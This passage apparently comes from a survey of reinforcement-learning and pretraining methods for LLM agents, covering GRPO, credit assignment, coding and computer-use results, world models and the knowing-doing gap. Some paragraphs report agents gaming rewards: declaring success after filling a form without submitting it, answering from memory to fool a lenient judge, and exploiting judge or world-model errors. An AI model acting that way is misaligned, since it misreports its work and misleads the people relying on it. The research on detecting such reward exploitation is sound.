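- clip(w, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_up) leaves w alone inside those limits and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit. The numbers ε_low and ε_up set how far a probability may move.
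- D_KL(p_θ ‖ p_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_θ/p_ref) over outputs of the new model. It is zero if the new model behaves exactly like the original, p_ref, and grows as the two drift apart.
- β sets how heavily that drift counts against the model.

The clip limits how much one small group can change the model. The divergence penalty guards against slower drift over many updates, which could make the model lose its other abilities. Earlier methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) usually train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory.

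### Four walks across a frozen lake

One of the games in the MS-GRPO experiments is Frozen Lake, a grid of ice with holes in it. Reaching the goal earns 1, falling into a hole ends the game with nothing, and each invalid action costs 0.5. Suppose the model makes four attempts on the same grid:

| Attempt | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| Makes one invalid action, then reaches the goal | 0.5 | +0.45 |
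| Falls into a hole | 0.0 | −0.45 |
| Makes one invalid action, then falls into a hole | −0.5 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.3125 ≈ 0.56, so the clean success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.56 ≈ 1.34. If the model gave the token "Right" a probability of 0.40 during that attempt, the update pushes that probability up. With both clipping limits at 0.2, the push stops at 0.40 × 1.2 = 0.48. For a token with the same probability in the worst attempt, the downward push stops at 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32.

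If all four attempts had fallen into holes without an invalid action, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. This happens often on hard tasks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that a group of eight attempts, each with a 0.1 probability of success, has a 43% chance of all failing or all succeeding. Starting reinforcement learning from a very weak agent is therefore mostly a waste. In experiments by Raoof and colleagues, reinforcement learning without prior imitation raised Qwen3-8B's score only from 2.7% to 3.6%.

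### Which step earned the reward

The table also shows a flaw in giving every step the whole episode's result. The second attempt beat the average, so every token in it becomes more likely, including the tokens of the invalid action that lost half a point. In the third attempt, every move before the one that caused the failure may have been excellent, but all of them become less likely. Deciding which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and rewarding every step equally is the crudest solution.

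Learning from whole-episode results can still work because errors average out. Over many groups, attempts with an invalid action will score lower than similar attempts without one, so the probability of invalid actions falls. But the longer the trajectory, the more attempts this takes. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem, puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. In a long trajectory, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of sensible actions after it. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training of language models nevertheless uses whole-episode results, because a single reward for the final outcome is usually the only one available.

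MS-GRPO does this deliberately. It also gives the model only the rules and the current board at each step, with no history. This keeps prompts short and loses little in Frozen Lake, where the board contains everything that matters. In ALFWorld, an agent without a history could not tell which drawers it had already searched.

Dilkes and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, separately on Frozen Lake and on Snake, in which an apple adds 1 to the reward and a collision subtracts 3. They repeated each training run eight times. To save time, they generated up to 100 attempts per group but trained on only 25, favouring those with the most extreme advantages. This made training 3.5 times as fast as using all 100, with about equal results. They also tested each agent on games it had not trained on.

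| Trained on | Tested on | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Frozen Lake | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| Frozen Lake | Frozen Lake with slippery ice | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Frozen Lake | Snake | −2.70 | −2.67 |
| Snake | Snake | −2.61 | −1.49 |
| Snake | Snake with poisoned apples | −3.30 | −3.51 |
| Snake | Frozen Lake | −0.21 | 0.05 |

On Frozen Lake, the trained model beat Qwen2.5-72B, a model 24 times its size, which scored 0.38 without training on the game. On Snake, it did no better than the larger model on average, and results varied widely between training runs. A pretrained model is a poor starting point for a single simple game. A DQN, a small network that learned Snake from scratch without language, scored 4.58, while the best of the eight language agents scored 0.45.

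The results on unfamiliar games are weak too. Training on Frozen Lake did not help on Snake. Training on Snake helped somewhat on Frozen Lake, but scores there can fall below zero only through penalties for invalid actions, so part of the gain may come from better-formed answers. The most worrying case is the version of Snake with poisoned apples, where the prompt stated that eating an apple now lost a point. Training had strengthened the habit of pursuing apples so much that the best Snake agent kept doing so despite the instruction, and it did considerably worse than the untrained model.

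### Rewards for steps and plans

A finer approach rewards parts of the trajectory separately. *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write a plan, follow it and revise it after each observation. In the first of three training stages, another model, DeepSeek-V3, supplies the plans and scores each action 2, 1 or 0 for how well it follows the current step. In the second, the agent learns to write its own plans, which DeepSeek-V3 grades from 1 to 5 for correctness, how easily the agent can carry them out, and format. In the third, the reward depends only on the output format and the overall result. The overall result, which is also part of the reward in the earlier stages, earns 2 for an efficient success, 1 for a success with detours and 0 for a failure.

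The table gives average scores on six tasks, including ALFWorld and the word game Wordle. Two of the six did not appear in training.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain GRPO | PilotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 | 63.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 63.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 67.0 | 69.8 |

PilotRL scored highest with every model, and all three results were slightly above GPT-4o's 68.0. Still, it's hard to attribute this to the finer rewards, because the plain GRPO agents didn't plan. Asking the untrained models for a plan raised their scores by 3.6 to 7.7 points, about as much as PilotRL's lead of 2.8 to 7.1 points over plain GRPO. DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the environment and judged the attempts during training, then judged the final tests, so an agent could score higher by matching that model's preferences. In a better-controlled comparison from the same paper,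 using all the rewards at once gave an average of 67.3, against 69.6 for the three stages.

Other methods avoid a judge by comparing actions taken in the same situation. If several attempts reach the same web page and those that click "Filter" succeed more often, the click gets credit. But many situations occur only once, so there is nothing to compare. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) therefore also compares similar situations and gives closer matches more weight. It reports consistent improvements, though only for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

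Zhang proves that records of past attempts cannot always show whether an action helped. If an agent's choice between two actions always matches a hidden coin toss, and every attempt succeeds, the record never shows the other action being taken after the same toss. It is therefore consistent both with an action helping and with the same action hurting. The reliable test is to return the environment to the same state and try both actions. This is possible with a chess position, but not with a live website on which the agent has just placed an order.

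### Results from 2026

Despite such crude credit, reinforcement learning now works on much harder tasks than Snake. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. They used no imitation stage and went through the tasks about once. The reward is the share of requested checks that the finished work passes, such as 0.25 for 3 of 12, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. Partial credit lets the model learn from groups of attempts in which none fully succeeds.

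| Test | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to existing code) | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE (new features) | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon (large software projects) | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

Each new figure comes from a single run, and the rise on SWE-Marathon amounts to only four more projects, but the overall improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The authors' company, Surge AI, built the training tasks.

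Individual runs show that training mostly taught the model to finish the job. In one task, the untrained model built nearly everything correctly but put two functions in the wrong place, and passed 121 of 137 tests. The trained model followed the specification and passed all of them. Across DeepSWE, the untrained model's median failed attempt passed 86% of its target tests. Training also reduced the median number of steps on DeepSWE from 150 to 98.

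Agents that operate screens have improved in a similar way. Microsoft's *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) is a vision-language model with only 4 billion parameters that receives screenshots, controls the mouse and keyboard, and can run commands in a terminal. It first learned to find things on a screen. It then imitated teachers that used the mouse and keyboard, then the terminal, then both, before reinforcement learning on 1,988 tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, it scored 45.6% after imitating mouse-and-keyboard work, 55.8% after all the imitation and 66.0% after reinforcement learning. People score 72.4% and GPT-5.5 scores 78.7%. Reinforcement learning also cut the average number of model calls per task from 21.6 to 18.8.

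Developers of leading models also train on agent tasks, but publish little about how. Mehta and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as a standard stage in training coding agents, and cite Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, whose training combined it with agent data produced on a large scale. DeepSeek's paper on its V4 model has more than 50 pages on the architecture and training process, but Raoof and colleagues point out that only two paragraphs describe the training data. A "fixed" model inside a harness has therefore usually had a good deal of this training already. It is unclear how much another round aimed at a user's own tasks would add.

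### Narrow gains and lost abilities

The poisoned apples suggest that an agent learns little beyond its training tasks. The Kimi results are the best evidence against this. Two of the six tests used harnesses the model had never trained with, and scores rose by more than 14 points on both. Four of the six came out after Surge AI had collected the training tasks. But all six involve writing code or working at a command line. Mehta and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work, in which training on office tasks raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

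Reinforcement learning seems to transfer better than imitation. In the PilotRL experiments, plain GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning by about three points on the two unfamiliar tasks with each of the three models, even though only the supervised agents had plans to guide them. However, *RTPO* (2026) reports that models that improve on short tasks often get worse as the number of turns grows.

Training may not add any new ability. Mehta and colleagues cite Yue and others (2025), who argue from reasoning tasks that much of the gain comes from making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. In that case, pass@1 would rise much more than pass@k for large k. Kimi's rise from 0 to 5 of 66 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 isn't clear evidence of new ability, because each task was attempted only once and the original model might have solved those five given fifty attempts.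 More frequent success is still valuable to someone who needs an agent to work the first time. Schmied and colleagues (2025) likewise used reinforcement learning to narrow the gap between working out the right action and taking it.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared dozens of models trained by imitation with dozens trained by reinforcement learning, and found that imitation caused substantial forgetting as models learned new skills, while reinforcement learning caused much less. Forgetting closely followed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. This makes sense because reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, whereas imitation pushes it towards a teacher's outputs, however unlikely they were. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found the same trade-off when training Qwen2.5-3B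 on science questions. The model learned faster by imitation but lost more of its earlier abilities. The paper also reports that divergence doesn't fully predict the loss.

Even if agents trained by reinforcement learning forget less, they can still forget, and *TSRL* (2026) treats this as a practical concern. Mehta and colleagues left out the divergence penalty and tested Kimi only on programming and command-line work, so we can't tell from their results whether it got worse at anything else. However, they trained a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

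### Exploited rewards and collapsing runs

Reinforcement learning increases whatever earns reward, which may differ from what the developer wanted. In chess or code, a program can check the outcome. For work on a screen, developers often let a vision-language model judge the final screenshot, and *Mage-VL-Cowork* shows that such a judge can greatly overestimate success. On a common web benchmark, the judge's instructions were to believe an agent's text even when the screenshot didn't support it. When Microsoft's team instead checked the pages visited and the site's database, five agents scored 13 to 33 points below their published results. Some had answered from memory or from a search snippet, and others had declared success after filling in a form without submitting it. An agent trained on such a judge's verdicts would learn to do these things more often.

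Part of the damage can be repaired. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, treat the judge's verdict as a noisy signal and correct the reward for its errors, which raised success by 5.1 points over training on the raw verdicts. In a standard correction of this kind, if a judge accepts 90% of real successes and 20% of failures, a reward of 1.14 for acceptance and −0.29 for rejection averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. This works only if the error rates stay constant, and an agent that learns which screens fool the judge will change them. Checks like the one in the Kimi training, where breaking old code cancels the whole reward, are harder to get around.

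Training can also fail outright. *T²PO* (2026) reports that performance can collapse suddenly during training, depending partly on the random seed. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes some collapses to control tokens, the markers that give a tool call its structure. Training can make the model so likely to produce these tokens that its tool calls stop working. Alternating reinforcement learning with periods of imitation kept training steadier than mixing the two in every update.

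*RAGEN-2* (2026) found a less obvious failure, in which agents' reasoning looked varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the task. Developers commonly monitor entropy, which measures how varied the outputs for one input are, so it looked normal despite the failure. An estimate of how much the reasoning depended on the input predicted performance much better. Such failures make reinforcement learning laborious, but the Kimi and Microsoft runs show that both a very large model and a small one can be trained this way without collapsing.

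### Closed weights

Anyone can put a harness around a model, but changing a model's weights requires access to them, and the makers of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models don't release theirs. A team that wants to run the training itself has to start from an open-weight model. How much performance it gives up depends on the task. In a comparison from November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 89.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the open-weight Qwen3.8-Max at 86.6%. The gap is much larger on NL2Repo, where the agent builds a whole code repository from a description (75.3% to 55.9%). Even after its training, Kimi scores 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, well below the 79.2% that the comparison gives for Claude Opus 5, though the harnesses may differ. For a team that only wants the best available coding agent, renting a closed model and improving its harness is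 probably the better choice.

The case for training is stronger when a small model is enough, as when *Mage-VL-Cowork* has to run locally on a laptop, or when a company has many similar tasks and a reliable way to check the results. Closed models can still serve as teachers. Imitation and DAgger need only the teacher's text, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could correct the larger of the two students that Lauffer and colleagues trained. On-policy distillation can't use such a teacher because it needs the probability of every token, which providers of closed models generally don't release.

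## The case for building agents from interaction data upward

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. Liu and colleagues argue that agents need their own pretraining, because text mostly records high-level abstractions. A recipe may include washing a knife, but not how hard to grip it or what to do when it slips. An agent in a physical or virtual world needs these low-level details. It also has to learn how each action changes the situation and use feedback on whether the action helped. Liu and colleagues therefore want to pretrain agents the way language models are pretrained, but on records of interaction instead of web pages.

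Liu and colleagues define a foundation agent as having a unified representation, which puts states, actions, rewards and dynamics from every environment into one common format. This is hard because a chess position and a robot's joint angles look nothing alike as raw data. The agent also has a unified policy interface, so one model chooses the actions in robotics, games and healthcare. It makes decisions interactively, coping with chance, missing information and sometimes other agents. Language models got a common format and interface with little effort because nearly any language task can be written as text in and text out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that decision tasks have no such form yet.

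Their roadmap begins with collecting large-scale interaction data from internet videos, robots and simulators. Developers then pretrain the agent on this data, mostly without rewards, and adapt it to particular tasks through fine-tuning or prompting. Finally, they connect it to a language model, which is one part of the agent rather than its core and contributes general knowledge, human values and readable explanations.

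### Turning trajectories into training data

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, processes a sequence of tokens. To turn a trajectory into tokens, the software converts each piece into a vector of numbers and adds information about its time step and its type (observation, action or reward). Developers can use one token for a whole action or one for each of its dimensions.

In *An Interactive Agent Foundation Model*, Durante, Gong and colleagues chose the finer division for a simulated robot arm whose gripper can move in three directions and turn about three axes. They divided each of these six movements into 21 steps, with a token for every step, and added two tokens for opening and closing the gripper. These 128 tokens can express about 170 million actions (2 × 21⁶). This approach makes sequences longer and loses some precision, since the arm can't make movements that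 fall between two steps.

The network then learns by predicting some parts of a trajectory from others. As before, hₜ is the history, oₜ the observation, aₜ the action and θ the model's weights. Rₜ is the sum of rewards from step t to the end, and τ is the whole trajectory. The main objectives minimize these losses:

- Next action: −log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ). This is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, applied to a far larger and more varied collection of trajectories.
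- Return-conditioned action: −log P_θ(aₜ | hₜ, Rₜ). The model also receives the return that followed, so it learns which actions go with good results.
- Forward dynamics: −log P_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ). The model predicts what the agent will observe after its action.
- Inverse dynamics: −log P_θ(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁). The model works out which action led from one observation to the next. If a knife is on the counter in one frame and in the gripper in the next, the action was to take it.
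- Masked prediction: −log P_θ(masked part of τ | rest of τ). The software hides random pieces of the trajectory and the model fills them in.

Return conditioning lets a model learn from mediocre data. Suppose 100 recorded games of Frozen Lake pass through the same square. Sixty players went left, and 6 of them reached the goal. Forty went right, and 30 of them reached it. A model trained to predict the next action goes right 40% of the time, matching the players. A return-conditioned model goes right with probability 30/36, or 83%, when the harness sets the target return to 1. But the method does not distinguish luck from skill. If one action always earns 1, and another earns 10 once in a hundred tries and otherwise nothing, a model given a target of 10 chooses the second action every time, although it earns only 0.1 on average.

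A model trained to predict the next action can learn mostly to repeat the previous one. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance, 2025) used recordings of people playing video games that captured an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, and over 90% of actions repeated the one before. With standard training, a model predicted 59% of actions correctly, but only 12% where the action changed. When the team halved an action's training weight with each repetition, overall accuracy fell to 47%, but accuracy at the changes rose to 39% and success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

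The same team found that small recording delays could turn next-action prediction into inverse dynamics. If a key press is recorded after its effect appears on screen, the model learns to infer the action from the effect, which is useless when it must choose an action before the effect exists. They corrected the timing by tracking the mouse cursor from frame to frame.

Masked prediction is the most flexible of these objectives. *SUAVE* (2026) trains one robot model this way on language, video and actions. Hiding the next frame makes the model predict what will happen. Hiding the actions makes it choose them, and hiding both makes it generate an image of a subgoal and the actions for reaching it.

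### Early generalist agents

In 2022, DeepMind trained Gato to predict the next token in expert recordings from many tasks at once. The single network, with 1.18 billion parameters, could play Atari games, control a robot arm and answer questions about images. However, Liu and colleagues point out that such expert demonstrations are expensive to collect.

Durante and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 277 million parameters, on 13.4 million video frames from two simulated robot tasks and two video games. They combined three training losses, for predicting the words of the instruction, predicting actions, and reconstructing images with 75% of their area hidden. Even this model started from two pretrained models: OPT-125M, a small language model, and CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned images. The table compares fine-tuning on each task with and without the agent pretraining.

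| Test | Without agent pretraining | With agent pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN (robot arm), one step | 20.6% | 64.8% |
| CALVIN, five steps in a row | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Language Table (pushing blocks) | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| Minecraft, overlap with human actions | 0.174 | 0.272 |
| Bleeding Edge (team combat), overlap with human actions | 0.238 | 0.411 |
| Judging patients' agitation from hospital video | 70.3% | 95.7% |

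Most of the apparent gain in the hospital result came from a weak baseline, since a simpler model built from CLIP and OPT reached 92.6% without any agent pretraining. This makes the result less remarkable as an example of transfer, even though the pretraining contained no medical data. On Language Table, RT-1, a robot model trained on much more robot data, scored 74%. The game scores measure only how closely the predicted actions match a recording, not whether the agent would have won.

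### Experience that no person has recorded

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, favour learning from interaction more because it can reveal what nobody has discovered yet than because it can supply what text leaves out. A model trained on the writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. Rewards based on human judgement have the same limit, because an agent can't learn a better strategy if its judges underrate it.

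Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on the consequences of their actions. A tutoring agent might learn from its student's exam results instead of an expert's opinion of its lesson. But an agent pursuing one measurable signal may neglect what its user wants. Silver and Sutton suggest a separate network that combines signals according to the user's goal and adjusts the reward when the user is dissatisfied. The agent could still exploit errors in that network between adjustments.

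Silver and Sutton's leading example, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.7 Code was trained in a similar way, with program tests as the reward, but on separate tasks instead of one continuing stream of experience. So a good part of what Silver and Sutton wanted now exists, built on pretrained language models.

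### Practising inside a world model

Learning from real experience can be slow and, for a robot, dangerous. An agent can instead practise in a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop, often in response to an action.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) used this idea in Dreamer 3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. All of its Minecraft agents found diamonds within 100 million steps in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it play the game. It learned to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and did substantially better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, with a hundredth of the data.

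Dreamer 4 trains in three phases. First, one network compresses the video frames, and a transformer learns to predict the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the player's actions. Only a small part of the video needs action labels. Next, the researchers add a code for the current task, and the transformer learns to predict the recorded actions and rewards. Finally, the agent starts from a recorded moment and chooses an action, the world model generates the result, and a reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning improves the policy over many of these imagined runs, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitated behaviour.

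The part of the transformer that predicts the future has no access to the task code, because it might otherwise predict a diamond because the task is to find one rather than because the agent dug in the right place. Hafner and colleagues use no language model, which makes their agent the clearest success for the bottom-up approach, but it can't take a request in ordinary language, and Minecraft is a single game. A policy trained in imagination can also learn to exploit the world model's mistakes, much as other agents exploit a faulty judge. Hafner and colleagues note that more general video models still have trouble with the exact physics of objects.

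### Agents trained on gameplay

Most videos of people playing games don't record which buttons they pressed, but some players display a picture of their controller on screen with the pressed buttons lit up. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of these videos and trained a network to read the buttons, which it did with 96% accuracy. They covered the on-screen controller so that the game-playing model couldn't copy it, and discarded passages with little input because the model otherwise learned to do nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

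NitroGen contains no language model, though its image encoder comes from a family trained on images with text. It receives a single frame and outputs the next 16 controller actions. To measure what pretraining adds, Magne and colleagues left one game out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the model on it and trained an identical network from scratch with the same data and computation. With 30 hours of data from a three-dimensional role-playing game, pretraining raised success by a relative 52% on combat and 25% on navigation, but only 5% on tasks specific to that game. NitroGen reacts quickly but can't plan far ahead or follow instructions.

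*Game-TARS* starts from a vision-language model and continues its pretraining on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of gameplay. The agent acts only through a mouse and keyboard, so the same actions work in every program. This general format had no advantage with less than 10 billion tokens of training data, but it allowed the team to combine data from many games. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%. Adding image descriptions, questions about images and agent records from other fields raised it to 72%.

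The gain from 42% to 65% strongly supports a central part of Liu and colleagues' case, that interaction data from one environment can help in another. The resulting agent also beat GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, all general models from 2025, on most maps of the shooting game Doom. When the agent wrote out its reasoning before every action, its Doom score fell from 13.2 to 7.2, partly because it sometimes stopped after reasoning that it had already reached its goal.

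Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) relies even more on a language model. Its core is Gemini Flash-Lite, fine-tuned mainly on recordings of people playing three-dimensional games. The model writes its actions as text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Mixing some of Gemini's original training data with the gameplay was crucial for preserving the model's ability to reason and converse. SIMA 2 can follow complex instructions and carry out tasks in games it has never seen, and the team reports that it closes much of the gap with human players. Its predecessor, which did not use Gemini, could follow only short commands and often failed in new situations.

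### Robots that predict video

Robot developers can now choose between two kinds of pretrained model. A vision-language-action model adapts a model trained on images and text, so it starts with knowledge of what objects are. World action models are built from video generators, which gives them initial knowledge of how things move. According to *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026), some world action models predict future frames first and use them to choose an action, while others generate frames and actions together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a system that generates both together and uses the predicted video as a plan for the robot's movements.

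In *SUAVE*, pretraining on robot video, together with training on videos of people, more than doubled scores on real robot tasks compared with training from scratch, and roughly tripled them under changed conditions. *WorldDiT*, by Wang, Praveen and colleagues (2026), leaves out the large vision-language model. Its network has fewer than a billion parameters and learns to predict actions and future camera images together. On the simulated robot tasks of LIBERO, no other method with results for all four task sets was both smaller and more successful, though larger models may have scored higher.

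### Storing skills instead of changing pretraining

An agent can also build up skills without new pretraining. Liu and colleagues cite Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent that stores skills it has mastered and retrieves them when they are useful. Each stored skill becomes a new action that the agent can combine with others. Voyager's language model doesn't change, so the skill library is part of the harness. Building the library takes much less compute than pretraining and can't make the model forget anything, but Magne and colleagues point out that agents of this kind depend on hand-built interfaces to the game. The library can't add a delicate movement if the interface has no command for it.

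*SIMA 2* instead trains new skills into the agent's weights. One Gemini model proposes tasks in an unfamiliar game, the agent attempts them, another model scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. This is learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, but a language model sets the goals and the rewards.

### Building with blocks

Building with blocks should reveal whether language models lack practical understanding of the physical world. To check this, Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2025) created a simulated robot and about 50 target structures in *BuilderBench*. In a later revision, they tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Some agents had one attempt at each structure, while others had three attempts and used Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its failures.

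The Reflexion agents solved over 90% of the easy tasks, such as stacking blocks. The best agent on the 27 hard tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with Reflexion, solved only two of them. Each agent had one run per task because of the cost, so those two successes may have been luck.

One hard task is to balance two cubes side by side on top of a single cube. The cubes are 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies 2 cm from the middle, exactly above the edge of the base, and the slightest disturbance tips it over. The solution is to turn the base by 45 degrees, so that its corners reach 2.8 cm from the middle and support both cubes. In its first attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 placed the same cube in the same way three times, and it fell each time. By the third attempt, the agent had described the structure in its notes as physically unstable without outside support. It had considered setting a cube at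 an angle but dismissed this as unlikely to work, and it settled for holding one cube in place. Its memory of earlier attempts did little good because it had drawn the wrong lesson from them.

Ghugare and colleagues found that the agents rarely tried things out just to learn what would happen. This supports Silver and Sutton's account of the problem, but the evidence does not yet support their proposed solution. Agents trained from scratch by reinforcement learning could learn to stack two blocks, but their success fell to zero as the tasks grew more complex, even though no task used more than four blocks. Agents that first explored without a task mastered one-block tasks, improved on two-block tasks and made almost no progress on three-block tasks.

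The comparison on easy tasks is also less favourable to language models than it looks. The models could order the robot to pick up a block and place it at given coordinates, and a conventional planner carried out the movement. The agents trained from scratch had to control a gripper directly, in a simpler simulation without the arm. The planner therefore supplied much of the low-level skill that Liu and colleagues say is missing from text. The experiments also did not test the kind of agent Liu and colleagues propose, which would be pretrained on large amounts of interaction, and all three language models have since been succeeded by stronger ones.

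### Is there enough data?

The internet holds far more text than records of robot actions, and people have to operate robots by hand to produce most of those records. Recent work has weakened this objection to building agents from interaction data. Dreamer 4 needs action labels for only a small part of its video, and *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026) pretrains a robot policy on videos with no action labels before adapting it to a particular robot. *WorldScape Policy 2.0* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2-AC, which learned from large amounts of video and could plan movements towards a goal image after training on limited robot data.

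Video doesn't cover every domain, however. Liu and colleagues cite wireless communication and power grid management, where there is little to film. They also warn that a model can predict the next frame well without choosing good actions. The gap between domains remains wide even among games, as NitroGen's 5% gain on game-specific tasks shows. Its training videos favour action games played with a controller, so it learned little about strategy games.

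Computation is a further obstacle. Gato trained for four days on 256 of Google's AI chips. Durante and colleagues used 192 graphics processors for 175 hours, although their model was thousands of times smaller than the largest language models. Liu and colleagues' own demonstration used a model with only 25 million parameters on five simulated movement tasks and five Atari games, and they compared it with no other method. They acknowledged that nobody knew how performance would grow with more data and larger models. The *Game-TARS* results now partly answer this for games. Running a large video model on a robot also takes a lot of computation, which *W2A* (2026) avoids by using the video model only as a teacher during training.

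### Have hybrids already absorbed the proposal?

*Game-TARS* and *SIMA 2* largely do what Liu and colleagues wanted, which was to combine language with interaction data, but in the opposite order, starting from a language model and adding interaction data afterwards. NitroGen starts from interaction data, and Magne and colleagues hope to add language and planning later.

Whether the order matters is still unclear. Experiments with *SUAVE* and NitroGen show that pretraining on video or gameplay beats starting from scratch, but not that it beats starting from a language model. *SIMA 2* did much better than its predecessor, but the two differ in more than the language model. A fair test would train two agents on the same interaction data with equal total computation, one starting from a language model and one not.

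Until someone runs that test, the case for interaction pretraining is strongest for robots and fast games, where timing and movement matter and text describes them poorly. It is much weaker for programming or customer service, where text already contains most of the detail an agent needs and starting from anything other than a language model would give up a large advantage.

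## Do agents choose badly because they do not know better?

Liu and colleagues want to pretrain agents on interaction because text leaves out much of the knowledge an agent needs. If agents choose badly because they lack that knowledge, a better harness won't help much, and fine-tuning can add only a little of it. But an agent can also have the knowledge and fail to use it. PaLM-540B washed its knife at the sink only when the examples in its prompt included plans. Its weights were the same with and without the plans, so it probably had the knowledge that people wash knives at sinks in both cases. Fine-tuning or a better harness might fix a failure like this, and either costs far less than a new kind of pretraining.

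Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for cases where a model states or computes the right action but then takes a different one. Measuring the gap requires a task with a known right answer and a record of the model's answer before it acted.

### Ten buttons

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models on bandit problems. The model chose repeatedly among coloured buttons, each of which gave a random reward around its own fixed, unknown average. It had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could. A player that always presses the best button so far may miss a better one, so it has to try the others too, but not so often that it wastes many presses on poor ones.

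A standard solution is the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm, which adds a bonus to each button's average payoff and presses the button with the highest total. A button's bonus shrinks each time it is pressed. In an example that Schmied and colleagues wrote as training material, the bonus is √(1/n) after n presses. The red button had paid 1.13 on average over three presses, so its total was 1.13 + √(1/3) ≈ 1.71. Green had paid 0.54 over four presses, so its total was 0.54 + √(1/4) = 1.04, and UCB pressed red. An untried button has an infinite bonus, so UCB presses every button once before it repeats any.

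The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the three models they tested, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. By this standard, 87% of its rationales were correct. Yet when the rationale was correct, the model pressed the best button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it made the greedy choice, meaning the highest-valued button among those it had already tried. (Schmied and colleagues give 64% in their introduction. The 58% in their measured results may be a share of all choices rather than of those with a correct rationale, but greedy choices far outnumber the best ones either way.)

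Under these definitions, if the model had already tried the best button, pressing it would have counted as the best choice, not a greedy one. So for every greedy choice in the 58%, the best button under UCB was one the model had never pressed. The model worked out that it should try a new button, then pressed a familiar one. Most of the measured gap is therefore a failure to explore, which is a narrower problem than a general inability to act on conclusions.

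Acting greedily isn't always a mistake, either. With twenty buttons, the two larger Gemma models had earned more than UCB after 50 presses, because UCB uses its first twenty presses to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short. In a longer game, the gains from UCB's early exploration would outweigh the losses.

### Greediness and frequency bias

When the models played without instructions to use UCB, they also explored too little. With ten buttons, the model with 2 billion parameters tried 40% of them, and the models with 9 and 27 billion tried 65%. They did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten presses. With twenty buttons, the larger models tried only 45%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried about a quarter of the ten buttons.

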